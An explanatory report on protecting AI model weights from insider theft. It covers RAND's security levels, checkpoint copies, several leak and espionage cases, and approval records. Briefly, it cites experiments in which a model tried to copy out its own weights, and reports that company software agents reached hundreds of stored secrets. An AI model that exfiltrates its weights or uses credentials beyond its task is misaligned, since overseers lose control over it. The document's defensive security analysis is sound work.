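# Securing AI model weights against insider theft: access, hidden copies, and records of approval and destruction

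## Model weights, their copies and the people who can reach them

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files that consist almost entirely of numbers. These numbers, called the model weights, are billions of values that training adjusts until the model's answers are good enough to use. Anyone who has a copy of the files, enough computing hardware, and software that matches the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which its designers settle before training starts) can run the model without any help from the developer.

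Most frontier AI companies keep their model weights private and sell access to the models over the internet. Outsiders have to break in to steal the weights, but insiders can already reach the files, or a system that can, through their work. Defending against insiders therefore requires access controls as well as records of who could reach each copy, who approved that access, and what happened to the copy when the project, contract or job ended.

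### What a thief gains

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) explained that it focused on the weights rather than the training data or code because the weights are the product of all the expensive inputs. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs hardware and knowledge of the architecture, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from their structure.

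Theft also ends the developer's control. A customer of an online model sends every request through the developer's computers, where the developer can log it, refuse it or close the account. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, points out that the developer can do none of this once the model runs on someone else's machines. Even the refusals that the developer trained into the model give little protection, because a thief can remove them with some further training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, makes the same point in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights, but his reasoning also applies to stolen ones because it depends only on where the model runs.

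Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not learn of the theft for months. Even then, it has no way to retrieve or delete the stolen copy, and the thief may already have made more copies at almost no expense. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

An old checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training or release) can still need guarding after its developer has stopped selling it. Rodriguez raised the objection with Nevo that models improve quickly, so stolen weights should soon lose their value. Nevo's answer, which seems right, was that this depends on the threat. The objection has some force in a race between countries or companies, though a theft could still save the thief years of work. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do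 serious harm, the danger remains even if the original developer has a better model a few months later.

### One terabyte

It helps to have a definite model in mind. Take one with 500 billion parameters, each stored as a number of 2 bytes:

500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte (TB)

A pocket-sized portable drive can hold all 1,000 gigabytes of the model. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes each second, so it can transfer the whole model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, the same copy takes a little over two hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower because links carry other traffic and disks have speed limits.

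RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. It regarded this size as a help to the defender because a large file is easier to watch and harder to move unnoticed. That advantage depends on someone monitoring the traffic. Thirteen minutes of traffic at full speed stands out on a quiet, well-monitored network, but it may not in a data centre whose machines routinely pass terabytes to one another all day.

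### The life of a checkpoint

During training, the computers periodically save a checkpoint so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. These checkpoints are larger than the weights alone because they also hold the data needed to resume training. With the widely used Adam method, this data comes to two extra numbers per parameter, which adds 4 TB to the terabyte of weights if each number takes 4 bytes. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need the extra 4 TB.

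Suppose the developer picks the last checkpoint for release. The checkpoint is in main storage, and the storage system keeps a replica on other machines, perhaps in another building, in case a disk or a whole site fails. Before routine maintenance, an administrator takes a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk or file system at that moment. If a colleague deletes the checkpoint the next day, the snapshot still contains it. Overnight, a scheduled job writes a backup to a separate system, where it may stay for months.

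The release team then places the approved version in a model registry, a catalogue from which other software fetches models by name and version number. Each server that will answer customers fetches the files and caches them on its own disk so that it doesn't have to fetch them again. It then loads the weights into memory, usually split across several accelerator chips because one chip cannot hold a terabyte. A service running on two hundred such servers would add two hundred copies on disk and two hundred in memory.

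Engineers may also want a version that is cheaper to run, so they round each weight to 1 byte or even half a byte. This shrinks the model to 500 or 250 gigabytes, often with little loss of ability. The reduced-precision version is nearly as good to a thief as the original, and at 250 gigabytes it crosses the 10-gigabit link in under three and a half minutes. It is also a different file, so a search for exact matches of the original will miss it. Finally, a partner such as a cloud company, a government customer or a research institute receives a copy of the weights and runs it on its own premises.

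RAND sorted the places where weights need protection into five environments: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations at another organisation. In the research environment, people take copies to experiment on and do not always delete them. RAND's list of routes to theft includes additional, less secure copies. People make some of these on purpose, such as backups or a research group's local copy, without the security team knowing about them or protecting them properly. Others survive by accident, such as leftover checkpoints or a copy that someone meant to keep for a day. Strong protection of main storage does not protect these copies, and a thief needs only one and will presumably choose the least protected.

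A management log records actions on the storage itself, such as creating, sharing or deleting a volume. A data-access log records each read or write of the stored contents. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, encryption in transit protects them as they cross a network, and encryption in use protects them in a server's memory while the processor works on them. Encryption at rest and in transit does little against an insider whose account has permission to read the weights, because the system decrypts the files for that account as it would for any other authorised user.

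### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person or a software agent with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else misuses. It is more useful to check what each person can access than to go by job title, which is a poor guide to who is an insider.

A researcher may be able to read the weights directly to fine-tune or study the model. According to RAND, most uses of the weights do not require free access to the full files, so much of this access exists for convenience. An infrastructure administrator may never open a checkpoint but still be able to snapshot the disk that holds it, restore a backup to a new machine, or give another account permission to read. Staff of a cloud provider or data centre have physical access to the drives or control over the systems on which the developer's machines run. A vendor often gets access as a side effect of another service, such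 as maintenance, monitoring or backup. An outside research partner may hold a complete copy on machines that the developer does not administer, and may keep it after the joint project ends.

The newest members of the list are software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with an account and a set of permissions. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage, and argue that AI models now meet both. They write about American government agencies, whose rules mostly define an insider as a person and so may not cover software, but a coding agent inside an AI company also fits both elements. They cite experiments in which a model tried to copy out its own weights, but caution that behaviour in a contrived test does not show what a model will do in ordinary use.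 There is still little evidence from outside such tests, although International Business Times reported in *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) that OpenAI's own agents penetrated the company's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

Weights can leave through an insider's access for different reasons, and the reason affects which defences work. A malicious insider takes them knowingly, whether for money, from conviction or under threat. A careless insider means no harm but puts a copy where it should not be. RAND's examples from outside AI include an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose stolen laptop held personal records of 17.5 million people. An impersonated insider is one whose password or device an attacker has obtained and uses to act in their name, so even an accurate log will show the wrong person's name. Training helps against carelessness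 but does little about malice. Limits on what any one account can do help against all three.

Nevo calculated how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read the weights. Suppose 50 employees have permission to read the files, and you are 98 per cent sure of each one that they would never steal the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of a leak. With ten such people the risk falls to about 18 per cent.

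The calculation treats the 50 decisions as independent. People who share a manager and a grievance may well act alike, which would make a leak by at least one of them somewhat less likely than the formula suggests. Nobody has measured the 98 per cent figure either. The calculation also covers only deliberate theft, so carelessness and stolen passwords add to the risk. The exact result is therefore unreliable, but the general argument is persuasive: trust in the whole group can be low even when trust in each person is very high. The experts whom RAND consulted nevertheless disagreed over whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

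### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's study lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They include malicious code, stolen passwords, flaws in access control, tampering with suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of employees. The study has no separate category for insiders. It places bribery and extortion under human intelligence, suppliers who hold sensitive information under supply chain attacks, and forgotten copies under ways of bypassing the main security system.

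The study then sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), and a system at that level would probably stop an attacker of that class.

| Level | What it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
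| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
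| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and RAND expects the same measures to hinder attackers who pose as employees. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while noting that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 in full without claiming to protect the weights from its own staff. SL2 still lays some of the groundwork by requiring logs of sensitive interactions and limiting all copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems.

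RAND puts a disgruntled engineer in the same class as a crime syndicate because a solid defence against either takes a similar investment. The measures overlap only in part, and SL3 includes both sets. The insider in this class has modest resources. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has the same access and the backing of a state, and so belongs with the attackers of the two highest levels. A company that reaches SL3 therefore has a defence against a disgruntled employee, but not necessarily against one working for a foreign state.

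These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom rated only a minority of the attack vectors, and it describes its scores as a rough centre of opinion, not as averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and split over SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The levels are reasonable as a shared vocabulary but less reliable for predicting which attackers will succeed.

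### Weights and know-how

Insiders can also take an AI company's other secrets, above all the know-how behind its models: training methods, design choices and lessons from failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to this know-how, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of these involve people watching, listening or talking. The new vectors include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and the risk from former employees, which the experts thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit.

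Weights differ from know-how in their size and in where they can be kept. A terabyte of weights has to leave over a network or on a drive, while a valuable idea can leave in what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires weights to be kept only on servers, never on laptops, which removes a whole family of attacks. No such rule can work for know-how, because researchers need it in their heads, their code and their documents. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that anyone with access to the code at OpenAI could see the technical details of many projects. Companies have begun to train staff to deal with this risk. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from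 OpenAI's sessions in which a friendly stranger at a playground turns out to be a spy.

The value of stolen weights and stolen know-how also depends on the thief. Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. Know-how lets a thief build better models for years, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it believes attackers are more likely to target the weights.

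When a collaborator leaves, the organisation cannot take back what they remember and has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, which they may break. Model weights are easier to control because nobody can memorise 500 billion numbers. Any copy that leaves with someone is a file on some machine, which the organisation can in principle find, lock or destroy if it knows the copy exists.

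## Known cases of insiders, partners and vendors exposing AI secrets

One set of Meta model weights leaked in 2023, and one set from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. Both leaks began with someone outside the company who had received the files with its permission. The public cases against AI companies' own employees concern documents and recorded conversations, and much of the public information about them is still allegation.

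### Weights that leaked from approved recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It did not publish the weights, but researchers could apply for them. Meta decided case by case, and those it approved downloaded the files to their own machines under a non-commercial research licence. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the full set on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which people pass pieces of a file to others as they download it. The four models had about 118 billion parameters in total, or 236 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link can carry in a little over half an hour.

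The leaker announced this leak, so nobody had to detect it. Meta asked websites to remove the copies they were hosting, but it could not regain control of the weights, because copies remained on private computers and BitTorrent has no central store of files to delete.

The person who posted the link presumably had Meta's approval or knew someone who did, but nobody has publicly shown who it was. Meta gave every approved researcher the same files, so the leaked copy matched all of theirs. Meta could have used its download records to list everyone who had fetched the weights, but the list alone would not have shown which of them passed the files on, or whether an attacker had taken the files from a recipient's machine.

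Mistral learned more about the source of its own leak. In late January 2024 an unknown account posted a model with 70 billion parameters, under the name Miqu, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold only as an online service. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of one of the company's early-access customers had leaked it. He said it was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

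A quantised model stores its parameters at reduced precision. At half a byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy of a model. If each customer's copy carries a different mark, the owner can also trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

Mensch did not say that the watermark identified the leaker. It may have, but Mistral may instead have had a short list of customers with that version, or the employee may have confessed. The case shows that a developer can trace a leak to one recipient, but tracing it did not recover the weights. Mensch publicly responded to the person who had posted the files by suggesting that they credit Mistral.

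### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. His job gave him access to the documents he took.

The fullest official account is the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. Evidence at the trial showed that between about May 2022 and April 2023 Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips and network card, its GPU systems, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned,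 he downloaded the material to his own computer.

Ding took no model weights, so nobody could have run a Google model with what he had. Someone with enough money and engineers might still have learned from it how to build the machines that train one. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

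Published figures for the theft differ because they count different things and come from different stages of the case. The original indictment, in March 2024, referred to more than 500 files. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 unique files in the second indictment, in February 2025. The trial evidence came to more than 2,000 pages. NDTV Profit also reports that the original indictment dated the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023.

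Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied the contents of Google's files into a notes application and converted them to PDFs before uploading them, which they described as a way to avoid being caught. A search for exact copies of the original files would have missed the PDFs, just as it would miss a reduced-precision copy of a model. Blocking uploads from work machines to personal cloud accounts avoids this weakness because the company does not need to recognise the file.

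Google confronted Ding in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. ABC News reported that the company had received an alert about some of his uploads and that an internal investigator questioned him. Ding replied that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google learned only afterwards that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in China. The FBI then obtained warrants to search his house and his cloud account.

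Prosecutors dated the uploads back to May 2022, so some record of them existed, if only in the cloud account itself. Nobody at Google seems to have acted on such a record while the copying was going on. Prosecutors also said that Ding had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building three times while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. The entry system logged the badge correctly, but the resulting record was misleading about where he was.

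A search for stolen files can find copies only where investigators look, so it cannot rule out copies elsewhere. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026), but the jury convicted Ding.

Ding was convicted on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions, but the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's view that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, during the months when he was copying, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the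 prosecution's evidence about China dated from after the copying, such as Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023.

On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each trade-secret count, but the standard range for the case was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and a little over $189,000 in restitution to Google. News reports differ on the size of the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* gives $25,000.

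Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which also reported that the US State Department had sanctioned his business network. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer* (Hess, 2026) reported that the October 2026 sanctions covered five Chinese entities. Despite the appeal, this is the best-established of the employee cases, because a jury heard the evidence and the judge who rejected half the counts upheld the theft convictions.

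### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model, which gave him broad access to the company's confidential information. xAI sued him in federal court on 28 August 2025, alleging that he stole trade secrets. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets after being paid $7M* (2025) describes the suit, whose claims about Li remain allegations.

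xAI claims that Li copied documents from his work laptop to at least one personal system on the day that about $7 million, mostly from selling his xAI shares, became available to him. Three days later, on 28 July, he resigned. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, with a start date of 19 August. On these dates, less than five weeks passed between the copying and the lawsuit, a far shorter time than at Google.

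The suit is about documents on a laptop, which RAND's rule about keeping weights on servers does not cover. xAI, the plaintiff, estimated that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars in research costs and years of work. No court has tested that estimate.

After resigning, Li signed a document stating that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies. xAI alleges that this statement was false and that he admitted, orally and in a handwritten document, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. Many employers ask departing employees to sign a similar statement. It may help the employer in court later, but it is weak evidence that the files are gone, because only the person who had the copies vouches for their deletion.

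xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not allow it another attempt. As Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains, she found no plausible allegation that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. That ruling is about OpenAI's conduct. It did not decide whether Li copied the files or whether his signed statement was true.

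OpenAI has since made a similar complaint. In a court filing of 27 November 2026, it accused a departing employee of sending dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers, according to *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM. The man had come from Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and returned to Apple in June. OpenAI claims that in July he presented its projects to Apple executives at Apple's request. The filing responds to a lawsuit that Apple had brought against OpenAI. The documents concern hardware, and the claim is still untested.

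### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

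The charge is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced a single count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The count carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025.

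The room had no security camera when the device was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan near it nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). An unattended bag in another room held his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it.

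Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that prosecutors believe the device was put in place around 28 September, two days before the security team found it. Prosecutors later told the court that Alfozan's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times. One device could not have recorded 160 hours of sound in two days. If the prosecutors' figures are right, either this device was in use before 28 September or he had used another one, and OpenAI failed to notice the recording for about three weeks.

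One of the meetings was between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also said that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool with access to internal information, about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. An internal assistant like this can save an insider a lot of searching, so its answers need the same access limits as the documents it draws on.

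According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors said that he had made transcripts with AI, sorted the recordings by date and uploaded some of them to Dropbox. They also found photographs on his phone of a partnership document marked confidential. Seizing the recorder and the laptop therefore does not account for every copy. Someone would also have to check the Dropbox account and anyone he had shared its contents with.

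The courts' view of Alfozan changed during the autumn, and on 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear for trial. Prosecutors had pointed to his one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. They also said that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. The defence replied that he was trying to become an American citizen and had a citizenship interview on 6 November. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports both sides' arguments.

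In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

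At the same hearing, however, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. This does not quite contradict what prosecutors had said the week before, because an engineer may have confidential material on a computer for legitimate reasons, and possession alone does not prove theft. Alfozan's lawyers present him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse motive. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that a judge had set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

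OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The investigation was still under way at the time, and no independent body has confirmed this. The statement's value as evidence depends on whether OpenAI's logs would have shown such access, including to backups and temporary copies.

The recordings and Ding's documents are also both small. At about 1 megabyte per minute, 160 hours of audio comes to roughly 10 gigabytes, a hundredth the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. An alarm set for large transfers could detect an attempt to copy a company's weights but miss everything that Ding or Alfozan allegedly moved.

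### Use of a model without a copy of it

In April 2026, unauthorised users went through a vendor's environment to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. They could use the model but did not take its weights.

That is much better for the developer, because it can close the account once it learns of the problem. Mistral did not have that option with Miqu. Unauthorised use can still do harm before the developer cuts it off, especially if the developer restricted the model because of what it can do. Users can also save the model's answers and train another model on them.

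A developer can vet its own staff and review their permissions every month and still not know who is using an account that a vendor controls. If several people at the vendor share one account, the developer cannot tell who made a request, even with a complete log. The vendor can fix this by giving each user a separate identity and sharing the list of users with the developer.

International Business Times reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's own software agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for a monitoring tool. Such secrets are passwords and access keys rather than model weights, but each may give access to a system that holds something more valuable.

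### Has an employee stolen a closed model's weights?

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known, confirmed case of an employee stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, which is a leading model whose developer does not release the weights. A case counts as confirmed if a court has found it proven, the employee has admitted it, or the developer has acknowledged it. LLaMA's weights leaked after they had gone out to approved researchers. Miqu, which Mensch described as an old model, came from a customer's employee. Ding took documents, xAI accuses Li of taking documents, and the charge against Alfozan concerns conversations.

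This is only limited comfort, because the known cases came to light after somebody did something conspicuous. The LLaMA and Miqu leakers posted the weights for anyone to download. Ding used Google's technology to pitch a company to investors, and a physical recorder was left behind a television, where someone could find it. An employee who copied a set of weights once, gave it to a single buyer and carried on working would do none of these things. A developer that discovered such a theft might also keep it secret to protect an investigation or its customers' confidence.

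The absence of public cases is weak evidence about the number of thefts, because nobody knows how likely a theft is to become public. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others, five thefts would all stay hidden with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the chance were nine in ten, a single theft would stay hidden only 10 per cent of the time.

The public record is reasonable evidence against a widespread trade in stolen closed weights. If someone had stolen a leading closed model and offered it to the public, users would probably have recognised it, as they began to do with Miqu within days. The record is very weak evidence against the quiet theft by a state-backed insider that RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop, because an intelligence service that ran the model on its own computers would have no reason to let outsiders try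 it.

The cases stood as follows in late November 2026.

| Case | Material and route | Who had access | Time before discovery | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of four models, posted on BitTorrent | Approved outside researchers | Public about a week after release | The leak is certain; nobody has publicly identified its source |
| Mistral (Miqu), 2024 | Reduced-precision weights of an old model, posted on Hugging Face | Employee of an early-access customer | Days after posting; time since copying unknown | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and its source |
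| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages, uploaded to a personal cloud account | Software engineer | More than 18 months | Seven trade-secret convictions stand, with an appeal pending; the judge threw out seven espionage convictions |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Documents, allegedly copied from a work laptop to a personal system | Engineer on Grok | Less than five weeks from alleged copying to lawsuit | Allegations only; a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI |
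| Former OpenAI employee now at Apple | Prototype documents, allegedly sent to personal phone numbers | Employee for six months | – | Allegation only |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings, some allegedly uploaded to Dropbox | Engineer in the product team | Two days for the device; about three weeks for the recordings, on prosecutors' figures | Pleaded not guilty; released on bond; trial set for 20 January 2027 |
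| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model through a vendor's environment | Unauthorised users | – | Use of the model, not theft of its weights |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | 956 stored secrets | Software agents inside the company | – | Agents read credentials, not weights |

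## How access to weights is granted, approved and revoked

Linwei Ding and the employee who leaked Miqu both started with legitimate access. A developer cannot know in advance which colleagues or partners will misuse their access, but it can decide how much each of them gets and for how long, require someone else to approve those decisions, and record them.

### One grant from request to revocation

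A researcher might want to study why the one-terabyte model refuses some harmless questions. She can do this without the weight files, because for each of 5,000 test questions she needs only one row of the model's final-layer output, the numbers the network computes just before it generates a word.

Her request states the purpose, the interface she will use and the exact checkpoint. Engineers often refer to checkpoints by labels such as "latest", but a colleague can later move a label to different files. A hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, is safer because changing a single number in the file changes the string. A large model is usually stored in many files, so the system hashes each one, lists the results and then hashes the list.

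The system issues her a credential only after two colleagues approve the request. Her software presents this digital pass whenever it contacts the model. It works for four hours, on one checkpoint and through one interface, and then expires automatically. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out persistent access for everybody, so people have to renew their permissions periodically. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the limit at one hour for privileged accounts on its cloud systems, after which the user has to log in again.

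The finished record might look like this, with invented names and values:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Ticket WA-2417, 9 November 2026, 09:12; R. Okafor, research team |
| Purpose | Final-layer output for 5,000 test questions, for a study of mistaken refusals |
| Checkpoint | Release version, 1 TB; hash of the file list 7c1e…b94d (shortened) |
| Interface | Runs the model and returns final-layer output; no permission to read, copy or snapshot files |
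| Approval | M. Lindqvist, checkpoint owner, 10:05; S. Rao, security, 10:40 |
| Credential | Starts 13:00, expires 17:00; works only from company laptop 0381 |
| Use | 13:04 to 15:52; 5,000 questions; 164 MB of output |
| Revocation | 15:58, when Okafor closed the ticket; a test request at 15:59 failed |
| Review | J. Hale, 10 November; output matches purpose |

Hale can check the size of the output with simple arithmetic. If each row holds 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes, 5,000 rows come to about 164 megabytes, which matches the log, whereas an output of 40 gigabytes would have needed an explanation.

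The system that carries out each step should record it in the log. The approval system records who consented and when, the credential service records when access started and ended, and the interface records what it returned. A form that Okafor filled in afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because she would be the only witness. The log should also keep refused requests, since a second attempt with a different stated purpose deserves attention. The whole record needs protection against later changes.

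### Why two approvals can fail together

Multi-party authorisation means that a sensitive action needs the recorded consent of at least one other person. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-person version from the American standards institute NIST to RAND's highest security level. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. The draft also requires technical enforcement, so that a single administrator cannot skip the approval.

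One way to enforce the rule is to split the key that decrypts the weights between two people. The system generates a random string r as long as the key k. It gives r to one person and gives the other the result of combining k and r with the exclusive-or operation. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key, but combining them the same way produces k. The parts should be combined inside a protected machine, or whoever rebuilds the key will have all of it. Other schemes let any two of, say, five people rebuild the key, so that one illness does not lock everyone out.

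RAND is strictest about full copies of the weights, such as those made to set up a new data centre. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copying operation and fix the number of copies in advance. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and it must be impossible to bypass them, for example with a "force submit" button or direct access to the files.

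Requiring two approvers can greatly reduce wrongful approvals if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each wrongly approves 1 per cent of the requests they should refuse, both will wrongly approve the same request in 0.01 per cent of those cases (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose both approvers always refuse nine out of ten bad requests, but the tenth comes from a senior colleague just before a launch, and each approver separately has a 10 per cent chance of giving in. Each approver's overall error rate is still 1 per cent, but both now approve 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of bad requests, or 0.1 per cent, which is ten times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

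Routine can weaken two-person approval more than pressure can. If each approver fails on 1 per cent of the requests they examine, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 per cent of requests. If the second approver examines only half the requests and otherwise trusts the first, the joint failure rate rises about fiftyfold, to 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.5 per cent.

Anthropic's coding tool prompts employees to review many of the commands it is about to run. The company judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely reason was that people become less cautious when almost no review turns up anything malicious. Someone who has approved 300 legitimate requests for weights in a row is in much the same position.

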